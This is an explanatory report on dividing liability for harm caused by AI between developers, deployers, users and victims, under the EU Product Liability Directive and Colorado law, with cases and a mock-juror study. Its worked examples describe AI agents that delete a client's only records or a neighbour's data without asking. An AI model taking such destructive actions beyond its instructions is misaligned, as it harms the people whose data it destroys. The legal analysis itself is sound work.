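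An overseas company that sells an agent directly online may have no importer or representative in the EU, and no warehouse company either, since software doesn't need storing. The friend might then have nobody in the EU to sue. A distributor that sold the agent becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the friend's request. The same applies to some online platforms, broadly those that lead consumers to believe the platform itself supplies the product.

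The user is not on the list because the user supplied no product. Under Article 13, the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the companies owe. Article 12 makes the developer and the deployer jointly and severally liable, so the friend can collect 100,000 dollars from either company. Colorado's general rule would yield 80,000 dollars.

Only the friend's own fault, or the fault of someone for whom the friend is responsible, can reduce the payment. Under Germany's bill, for example, a court may find the injured person partly at fault for not installing a safety update that the manufacturer supplied, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. This would rarely affect people who use an agent that runs on the deployer's servers, because they have nothing to install.

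Article 14 lets the company that paid seek contributions from the others, but it leaves the division to national law. Under Germany's existing product liability act, for example, the division depends mainly on which party predominantly caused the damage. A causal formula like the Shapley value could therefore be more relevant to a German judge than to a judge who has to compare degrees of fault. The developer's share is larger than the deployer's when it is based on causal importance, but smaller when it is based on the fault percentages in this example.

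Article 12 limits recourse against small software companies. A deployer can't recover the developer's share if the deployer waived its right of recourse in their contract and the developer was a small enterprise (roughly, fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover) when it put its model on the market. This holds even if the developer has since become large. The friend can still sue the developer for the full amount.

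The waiver makes sense if the deployer is a large company that would otherwise refuse to buy from a start-up. But the rule applies to deployers of any size, so a small one could sign a standard contract and end up paying for a flaw it had no means of finding. In June 2026, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the German and Slovak draft laws left the rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because companies can already agree on such waivers under ordinary contract law.

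Article 15 stops a company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. If the agent's terms of service cap compensation at the price of a subscription, the cap doesn't bind the friend, and it wouldn't bind the user either if the user's own private papers had been in the folder.

### Where the Directive is in force

EU countries must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

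Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had published drafts but not adopted them by late November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Austria didn't publish its draft until 23 October. The Bulgarian draft would apply to products marketed after 8 December even if parliament passes it after that date.

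If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't rely on it against a private company until the country acts, although judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The national laws may also differ. Denmark, for example, proposes to keep a separate rule under which a distributor can be liable unless it proves it wasn't at fault. A Danish shop that resold the agent might then have to defend itself even after naming its supplier.

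In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Directive. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault, but it wouldn't have set any party's share of the liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters more to the client in the deleted-records case than to the friend with the personal papers, because the proposal would have helped businesses as well as individuals.

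Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act doesn't solve the client's problem, because it imposes duties and fines but doesn't entitle an injured business to compensation.

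### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has adopted special rules for harm from AI used in decisions about people's access to education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. The rules, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May and it replaces the AI law the state passed in 2024. Deleting a client's accounts isn't one of the decisions the act covers, so the act wouldn't help that client.

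Section 6-1-1707, on liability, applies to claims of unlawful discrimination in which an automated system materially influenced the decision. When someone brings such a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section doesn't create a new right to sue.

The section's heading includes the phrase "no joint and several liability", but the text rules out such liability only where existing law doesn't already permit it. Each company will probably pay only its own share, because that is Colorado's general rule. This is uncertain because the rule covers injuries to people and property, and a court would have to decide whether a discriminatory refusal of a job counts as such an injury.

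A developer is liable under the section only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord uses a customer-service chatbot to reject tenants, and the chatbot's developer did none of these things for that use, the landlord can't pass any of the fault to the developer. A developer can't avoid liability merely by prohibiting a use in its manual while its sales staff promote it.

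The supplier of a general-purpose model may not qualify as a developer, because the definition excludes a company that has no actual knowledge that its component is being used in a decision-making system. This protects a supplier that can't monitor thousands of customers, but it also gives the supplier a reason not to ask what they are building.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to rank patients for a treatment programme. The system unlawfully ranks disabled patients too low, the clinic turns one away, and that patient's illness worsens, causing a loss of $100,000. A court finds the developer 30% at fault and the clinic 70%, and the clinic goes bankrupt. The Colorado act exempts many health-care providers from its duties to notify people about automated decisions, but it doesn't list section 6-1-1707 among the exemptions.

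In a Colorado discrimination case, the developer would probably owe 30,000 dollars, and the patient would bear the other 70,000. Under the EU Directive, the patient would claim for the worsened illness rather than for the discrimination. If the system was defective and caused the injury, the developer would owe all 100,000 dollars. Under Article 13, the clinic's carelessness wouldn't reduce the developer's liability, because the clinic is a third party. The clinic itself wouldn't be liable under the Directive because, unlike the deployer of the bookkeeping agent, it only used a finished product. The patient could claim against the clinic only under national rules on negligence, contracts or discrimination.

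| Issue | EU Directive | Colorado section 6-1-1707 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work | Unlawful discrimination in important decisions about people |
| Whether the developer must be at fault | No, but the product must be defective | Yes, for its share under the section |
| A liable company cannot pay | Any other liable company owes the whole sum | The injured person probably bears the missing share |
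| A use that the developer did not intend | The developer may be liable if the use was reasonably foreseeable | The developer is not liable under the section |
| Contracts that shift the cost between companies | Mostly left to national law | Void if they cover a company's own part in the discrimination |

Each law also leaves the other's main cases without a remedy. A qualified person who loses a job offer because of a biased system has a claim in Colorado but usually none under the Directive, unless the experience caused a medically recognised psychological injury. The friend whose papers disappeared has a claim under the Directive but can't use section 6-1-1707. The patient's case is unusual because the discrimination led to a physical injury. In Colorado, the patient could also sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, since the act preserves those claims, although several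 liability would normally apply to them too.

The laws conflict most sharply over foreseeable misuse. Suppose the developer sold the ranking system only for scheduling appointments, but knew that clinics were tempted to use it to choose patients. That knowledge could help the patient's claim under the Directive. Under section 6-1-1707, it wouldn't matter unless the developer had in some way designed, sold or configured the system for that use. A developer in Colorado can therefore limit its liability by defining the product narrowly. This is reasonable if deployers can see the limit, but much less so if the wider use is what makes the product attractive.

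### Contracts and indemnities

Courts and statutes determine what the injured person can collect, but companies often agree beforehand on who will ultimately pay. They commonly use an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability. If the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer against all claims involving the bookkeeping agent, the client can still collect 30,000 dollars from the developer under several liability. The deployer must then reimburse the developer, bringing the deployer's total to 80,000 dollars.

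A contract can also cap liability. Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the deployer, including for contribution claims, to 6,000 dollars, the fees for a year. Under joint and several liability, the client collects 100,000 dollars from the deployer. The court found the developer 30% at fault, so the deployer could normally recover at least 30,000 from it. Under the cap, the deployer recovers only 6,000 and bears the other 94,000. The result would be the same if the court had found the developer 60% at fault.

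Neither tool binds a client who didn't agree to it, and an indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay. If the deployer goes bankrupt, a jointly liable developer still has to pay the client 100,000 dollars and can claim under its indemnity alongside the deployer's other creditors.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers can usually be left to settle the matter by contract, since both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. This is convincing for a bank that buys a model for thousands of employees, but a three-person bookkeeping start-up will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. If every small deployer signs the same indemnity, the developer stops paying for losses caused by the flaw in its model and has less reason to fix it, even though retraining the model for 1 million dollars a year would prevent losses of 3 million.

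Companies can also shift losses to their customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. Article 15 of the Directive wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it protects only claims that the Directive covers. Those don't include claims for money that an agent loses through a bad payment or trade. A customer would have to challenge the contract under other law.

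Colorado's act goes further than the Directive in regulating deals between companies. Under the act, a contract can't make either the developer or the deployer pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. In the clinic example, the developer would have to pay its 30,000 dollars even if the clinic had promised to cover everything. The act makes an exception for uses the developer didn't intend, provided the developer gave deployers the required documentation, including known limitations and harmful uses.

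Colorado already had a similar rule for construction contracts. Its legislature found that companies were using these contracts to make others pay for their negligence, and it voided such clauses to give each business a financial reason to be careful. The same reasoning applies to AI developers and deployers, but the new rule covers only discrimination. In the deleted-records case, a Colorado court could enforce the deployer's indemnity like any other commercial term.

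### Insurance

Both of Colorado's rules still allow insurance. An insurer spreads the cost over many customers and can pay when the responsible company can't. Uncertainty about the deletion rate raised the deployer's expected loss from $3,000 to $11,100 a year. An insurer that can't resolve that uncertainty will probably charge for it, so better test results could save the deployer money even if they prevented no deletions.

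Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June 2026 that insurers were already factoring the Directive into their premiums and tightening their conditions. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury, and which liabilities they exclude. A company may have separate policies for product liability, cyberattacks and professional mistakes, yet find that none of them covers an accidental deletion by its own AI agent.

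An insurer that compensates the injured person may be able to recover the money by taking over that person's claim. Lawyers call this subrogation, and the Directive expressly allows the insurer to sue. If the friend had insured the personal papers, the insurer could pay the friend within weeks and then spend years arguing with the developer and the deployer about the defect.

Insuring the bookkeeper would change the original example the most. If a policy paid the bookkeeper's 20,000-dollar share, the client would get the full 100,000 dollars under several liability, joint and several liability or reallocation. Under all three, the developer would end up paying 30,000 dollars and the deployer 50,000. The deployer could require professional users to carry such a policy.

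## How courts and mock jurors have divided responsibility

The fault percentages in the deleted-records case are invented, and there are few real ones to compare them with. Many lawsuits over AI systems have settled or are still at an early stage, where the judge decides only whether a claim can proceed. The best-known verdict that divides fault by percentage is about a car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

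In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

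McGee settled a separate lawsuit with the victims' side, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. The claimants argued that Autopilot had inadequate warnings and three design defects: it worked on roads it was not meant for, it checked the driver's attention by detecting hands on the wheel instead of using a camera, and the car braked automatically only for objects in its own lane. Tesla (2025) argued in a motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

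The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of the total, or $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee's share came to $86.43 million, but the claimants can collect from him only what he agreed to pay in the settlement. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million despite McGee's carelessness, less any deduction for the settlement. That is far less than $242.57 million, because the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

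The percentages may also affect the punitive damages. Florida law normally caps these at three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that this means three times the $42.57 million it owes, or $127.71 million. If the cap is instead three times the full $129 million, the $200 million the jury awarded is well within it. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault adds $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages. Tesla points out that otherwise a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss could owe $3,000 in compensation and $900,000 in punitive damages. But punitive damages are supposed to reflect how badly the company itself behaved, so it is odd to reduce them because the driver behaved even worse.

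The jury gave no reasons for the 33%, so it is unclear how much of it came from the missing camera and how much from the warnings. Some of it may have had nothing to do with the crash. Tesla complained that the claimants' lawyers dwelt on Elon Musk's statements, on other accidents and on how the company had handled the crash data. In October 2025, after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over that data. Electrek reports that an independent researcher had recovered records that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist.

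Tesla's motion also shows how both sides can use a risk assessment. As proof of care, Tesla cited evidence that its engineers had considered, during development, that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The same evidence makes it hard to call McGee's inattention unforeseeable, although looking down for a phone while accelerating is an extreme form of inattention.

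In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury put no blame on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the claimant in that case was the driver, who had been drinking. Angulo and Benavides Leon, by contrast, had no part in driving the Tesla. Two verdicts on different facts can't show how much this difference mattered, but it is risky to treat 33% as a manufacturer's usual share of responsibility for a flawed driver-assistance system.

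Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, while the appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cap the punitive damages as Tesla proposes.

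Business groups also supported Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers will stop adding new safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for threats that aren't there and cause a collision behind it. That is a real trade-off for automatic braking, but a weak argument against stopping drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

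### Cases without percentages

According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. US employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, so the court had to decide whether Workday could be any of these.

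Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a desire to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the supplier could say it had not hired or rejected anybody.

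The case has advanced slowly since that ruling in July 2024 (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants. That decision required meeting only a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring such claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

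The ruling most relevant to dividing responsibility came in June 2026. Workday had argued that, as an agent, it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the judge disagreed and held that a supplier is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. An applicant can therefore sue one supplier instead of many employers. The ruling doesn't determine how a supplier and an employer should share the cost if both are liable, whereas Colorado's new law divides it by comparing their fault.

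Another order in the case limits access to evidence for such a comparison. In May 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so Workday did not have to hand it over. One reason was that Workday's lawyers had curated the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A supplier that tests its product through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep the results from people who say the product harmed them. This protection may encourage testing, but it makes it harder for a court to work out what the supplier knew.

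*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a division of roles like the one in the deleted-records case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company behind the service, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one that Google was liable as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component or how much of the harm was due to each company. The settlement amounts are not public, and they would reflect the cost and risk of a trial as well as fault.

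When a single company develops and deploys an AI system, it may try to pass responsibility to the user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected the defences that users could check the summaries and knew not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. A company that publishes a summary is speaking for itself, so this reasoning applies less well when an AI agent deletes files while following someone's instructions to tidy up records.

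Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. In 2024, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. Ordinary people find the idea that an AI can be responsible for its own actions more persuasive than the tribunal did.

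### An experiment with mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. The participants first learned simple versions of the legal tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four invented accidents, which produced 398 sets of answers. The victim lost $100,000 in every accident.

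| Accident | What happened | Answers that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes and shares fake recordings of an influencer's voice. A scammer uses one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passes on an AI diet to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor. | 10% |
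| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers. | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website on a shared server. The agent deletes a neighbouring shop's data without asking. | 37% |

The last accident closely resembles the deleted-records case, except that the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. On average, participants eventually assigned him 41% of the fault, so their answers are a poor guide to a case where the client did nothing wrong.

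Participants divided the fault for each accident three times. They first split it among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault again, with an on-screen calculator showing what each defendant could have to pay.

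About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two accidents. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35%, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. People who saw the AI systems they use every day as more able to plan or feel were hardly any more likely to blame the AI in the accidents, so telling jurors that an AI system has no feelings would probably not stop them from blaming it.

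### Where the AI's share of the blame went

In 97 sets of answers, participants blamed the AI and then had to reassign its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for any part of that share that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measure it in two ways because people disagree about where the AI's share should go.

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take on the AI's entire share, because the AI is its product and because an employer would be liable for an employee who did the same thing. The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties should absorb the AI's share in proportion to their existing fault, as happens in many US states when one defendant can't pay.

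For example, three participants each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor who used the AI, and 15% to the AI.

| New division | Author | Company | Editor | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
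| Participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, so 2 points went to the author and 6 to the editor, which counts as leakage under the absolute measure. Participant C gave the author and the editor more than either of these methods would, and reduced the company's share.

If the editor has no money and each defendant pays only its own share, the author would collect $55,000 under A's division, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's. Under C's division, the company would pay $10,000 less than its share was before the AI was excluded.

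By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 sets of answers, or 73%. It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 sets, or 27%. The researchers excluded two sets from this measure because those sets had put all the fault on the AI, leaving no other shares to scale up.

The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the company, because participants like B may only have been making the numbers add up to 100 again. But the proportional measure is a questionable standard for what jurors should do. An insolvent defendant is a separate party whose conduct the others usually didn't control, whereas the company built the AI and decided what it could do. On that view, B also assigned the company too little responsibility.

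The absolute measure, 73%, probably overstates how often participants misplaced the blame. The researchers designed two of the accidents, the fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, so that the company had not contributed to the harm. A participant who moved the AI's share to the user in those accidents was arguably correcting a mistake. The two accidents account for about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI.

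Both figures show how often blame leaked, not how much leaked on average. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without being told to exclude the AI, so some of the 27% may have changed their minds for other reasons.

### How reliable the percentages are

Before assigning percentages, participants answered questions about each party, including whether it had contributed to the harm and whether it should and could have prevented it. These answers predicted which party would get more of the fault. If a participant thought one party had both a duty and the ability to prevent the harm and another had only one of these, the first party usually received at least as much fault. This held in 84% of such pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random.

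The answers were much worse at predicting the size of each party's share. When a participant had described two parties in the same terms, their shares were within 10 percentage points in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random. The questions were crude, and two parties can both fail in a duty to very different degrees. Even so, if a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer and 30% to the developer, a court can trust that ranking more than the exact percentages.

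That is worrying for rules that depend on an exact percentage of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules: joint and several liability with a 51% threshold, the same rule without a threshold, a bar on compensation for victims with any fault, and a bar for victims with at least 50% of the fault. They expected participants who learned about one of these rules to adjust their percentages so that the victim could collect more.

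After participants learned the rule, only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed the relevant threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about rules without thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they increased the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 8.

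Few answers crossed the threshold, and nobody who explained such a change mentioned the money, so a judge who read only the explanations would not have suspected that the threshold played any part. One participant lowered the victim's fault for the data loss from 50% to 49% and gave essentially the same explanation as before. Under the rule that this participant had just learned, the change determined whether the victim could collect anything. Another raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, though the description did not include this. That change increased the most that the company could owe from $10,000 to $95,000.

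The results are stronger for some rules than for others. To test whether people will cross a threshold, the researchers needed participants who started on the wrong side of it but fairly close to it. The share of relevant answers in the researchers' chosen range was 88% for ordinary joint and several liability, but only 23% for the rule that any fault by the victim bars compensation. For the 51% threshold, the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of 15 points, so a substantial effect remains possible.

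Evidence from real trials suggests the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which compared US states that deny compensation to victims more than 50% at fault with states that only reduce it. Juries in the states that deny compensation were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%. The states may differ in other ways, but jurors who have spent days listening to an injured person may also be more willing to adjust a percentage than mock jurors reading a paragraph on a screen.

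Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without prompting jurors to invent fault. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would not help the victims in the 23 sets of answers in which blame shifted only to them, because jurors would still have reduced their compensation.

The participants differed from a typical jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 studies on the recruitment website Prolific. They heard no witnesses or lawyers and decided alone, whereas real jurors have to persuade one another, which might moderate an extreme answer like C's. The findings are also weak evidence of how courts would decide in most European countries, where professional judges usually rule on such claims and have to give reasons.

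### Earlier studies and the moral crumple zone

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues about cars controlled jointly by a person and an automated system. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the automated system less. But Matija Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The results seem to depend on whether people are judging two drivers who share one car or one driver at a time.

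People who blame a machine do not necessarily excuse the people behind it. In a 2018 study by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti, participants read about real AI failures. When the description included a moral violation, they saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the company, programmers or users. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues on who should pay for harm caused by machines, participants held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. This is in some tension with blame leakage, though the wording may explain part of the difference, because asking who should pay, rather than who was at fault, draws attention to who has money instead of who was careless.

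Research on ordinary lawsuits may help explain why victims are given some of the blame. The jury researcher Valerie Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. A juror with both attitudes could assign a large share of the blame to the company and still look for something the victim should have done, such as sending the manuscript as a view-only link.

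*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, is the best-known account of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over.

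Blame leakage is related but broader. In the experiment, some of the blame went to the nearest operator, as Elish would predict. Victims often received it too, even those who never touched the AI system, such as the writer whose manuscript was leaked. People may be looking for any human who could have acted differently, whether or not that person was operating the technology.

It isn't clear whether the Benavides jury made McGee a moral crumple zone by assigning him 67% of the responsibility. Elish's concept applies to people who receive more blame than their control over the events justifies. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and could have looked at the road. But according to Electrek, he trusted Autopilot to prevent a crash because of how Tesla had marketed it. If so, Tesla encouraged the inattention that it later blamed him for. The jury heard both arguments and rejected Tesla's claim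 that he was the sole cause.

A high share of the blame for the operator may therefore be fair, depending on what the operator could see and do. If the bookkeeper in the deleted-records case had been shown a clear warning that the only copy was about to be deleted, 50% might be fair. If the agent displayed nothing and finished in nine seconds, as at PocketOS, even the 20% assumed earlier would look high.

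No one yet knows how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. Tesla made both Autopilot and the car, and Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one company. *Garcia* might have provided an answer if it had gone to trial. Researchers could find out more cheaply by repeating the data-loss experiment with one company that trained the model and another that built the agent, and asking jurors to assign each a share of the fault.

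## How large the developer's share should be

Liability rules have two main purposes, compensating victims and preventing further harm, and a rule that achieves one may do little for the other. This is partly why people disagree about how much of a loss an AI developer should bear. Some would make developers pay whether or not they were careless, and others only if they were. Some would hold whoever deployed the system responsible first, and others would let the victim collect from any of the companies involved and leave them to divide the cost.

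### Strict liability for developers

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models can fail.
2. They can prevent most failures more cheaply than deployers, users or victims can.
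3. They can spread the cost of the remaining accidents over many customers.
4. A party with these advantages should pay for the harm even if it was careful.
5. Therefore, developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is one of the best-known supporters of this view. He would treat developing the most advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. In Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil is more concerned with harm to third parties, such as the client in the deleted-records case, than with how AI companies treat their own customers.

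The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, which include events causing at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or 1 billion dollars in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. The loss of one client's records would fall far below the threshold, but the bill also counts total harm over any 12 months. If 10,000 clients each lost records worth 100,000 dollars in a year, the total would reach 1 billion, though a court would have to decide whether lost records count as property damage.

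The first premise is only partly true, because the developer knows how often its model deletes records but not whether a particular client has a second copy. Supporters can reply that the client knows even less. The Future of Life Institute stresses that the evidence about design, training and safety choices is available only inside a few companies.

The second premise fails in the example used so far. Better backups cost each deployer 500 dollars a year and reduce its expected loss to 300 dollars. Retraining the model would cost 1,000 dollars for each of the thousand services, so it is no longer worth the cost. The deployers are the cheapest cost avoiders.

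In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking instead who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That could still be the developer, because it can collect reports from all thousand services and refuse to supply anyone without backups.

The third premise is true of a company with millions of paying customers, but not of a start-up. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that a heavy burden on developers may favour larger firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily. The model bill partly avoids this problem because few companies can afford to train models above its computing threshold.

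Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might also push AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that has to pay for every deployer's accidents may prefer to sell the bookkeeping service itself and control the backups.

The fourth premise is the most disputed, because it makes a careful developer pay for harm without considering how much good its model does.

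### Liability only for carelessness

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. One of the arguments concerns benefits to people who never pay the developer:

1. A new model can benefit many people besides the developer and its customers.
2. Strict liability charges the developer for all the harm, though it collects only part of the benefit, so it may discourage models that do more good than harm.
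3. In a negligence case, a court can consider the wider benefits when it decides how much care was reasonable.
4. Therefore, developers should pay only if they were careless.

A supporter of strict liability can accept the first premise but deny that it justifies leaving the client uncompensated. If the public benefits from a model, the government could subsidise it, which would spread the cost over all taxpayers instead of concentrating it on the people whose records disappear. Governments are bad at working out which models deserve a subsidy and how large it should be, but courts would have to make a similar judgement about benefits in every negligence case.

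Negligence can also be very hard to prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, even though standards of reasonable care are still emerging. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

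Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that would help victims. The first would widen the duty of care, so that developers could owe compensation for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second, a "malfunction doctrine", would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. Under this doctrine, the client might only have to show that the agent destroyed the sole copy of the records in response to a vague request. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

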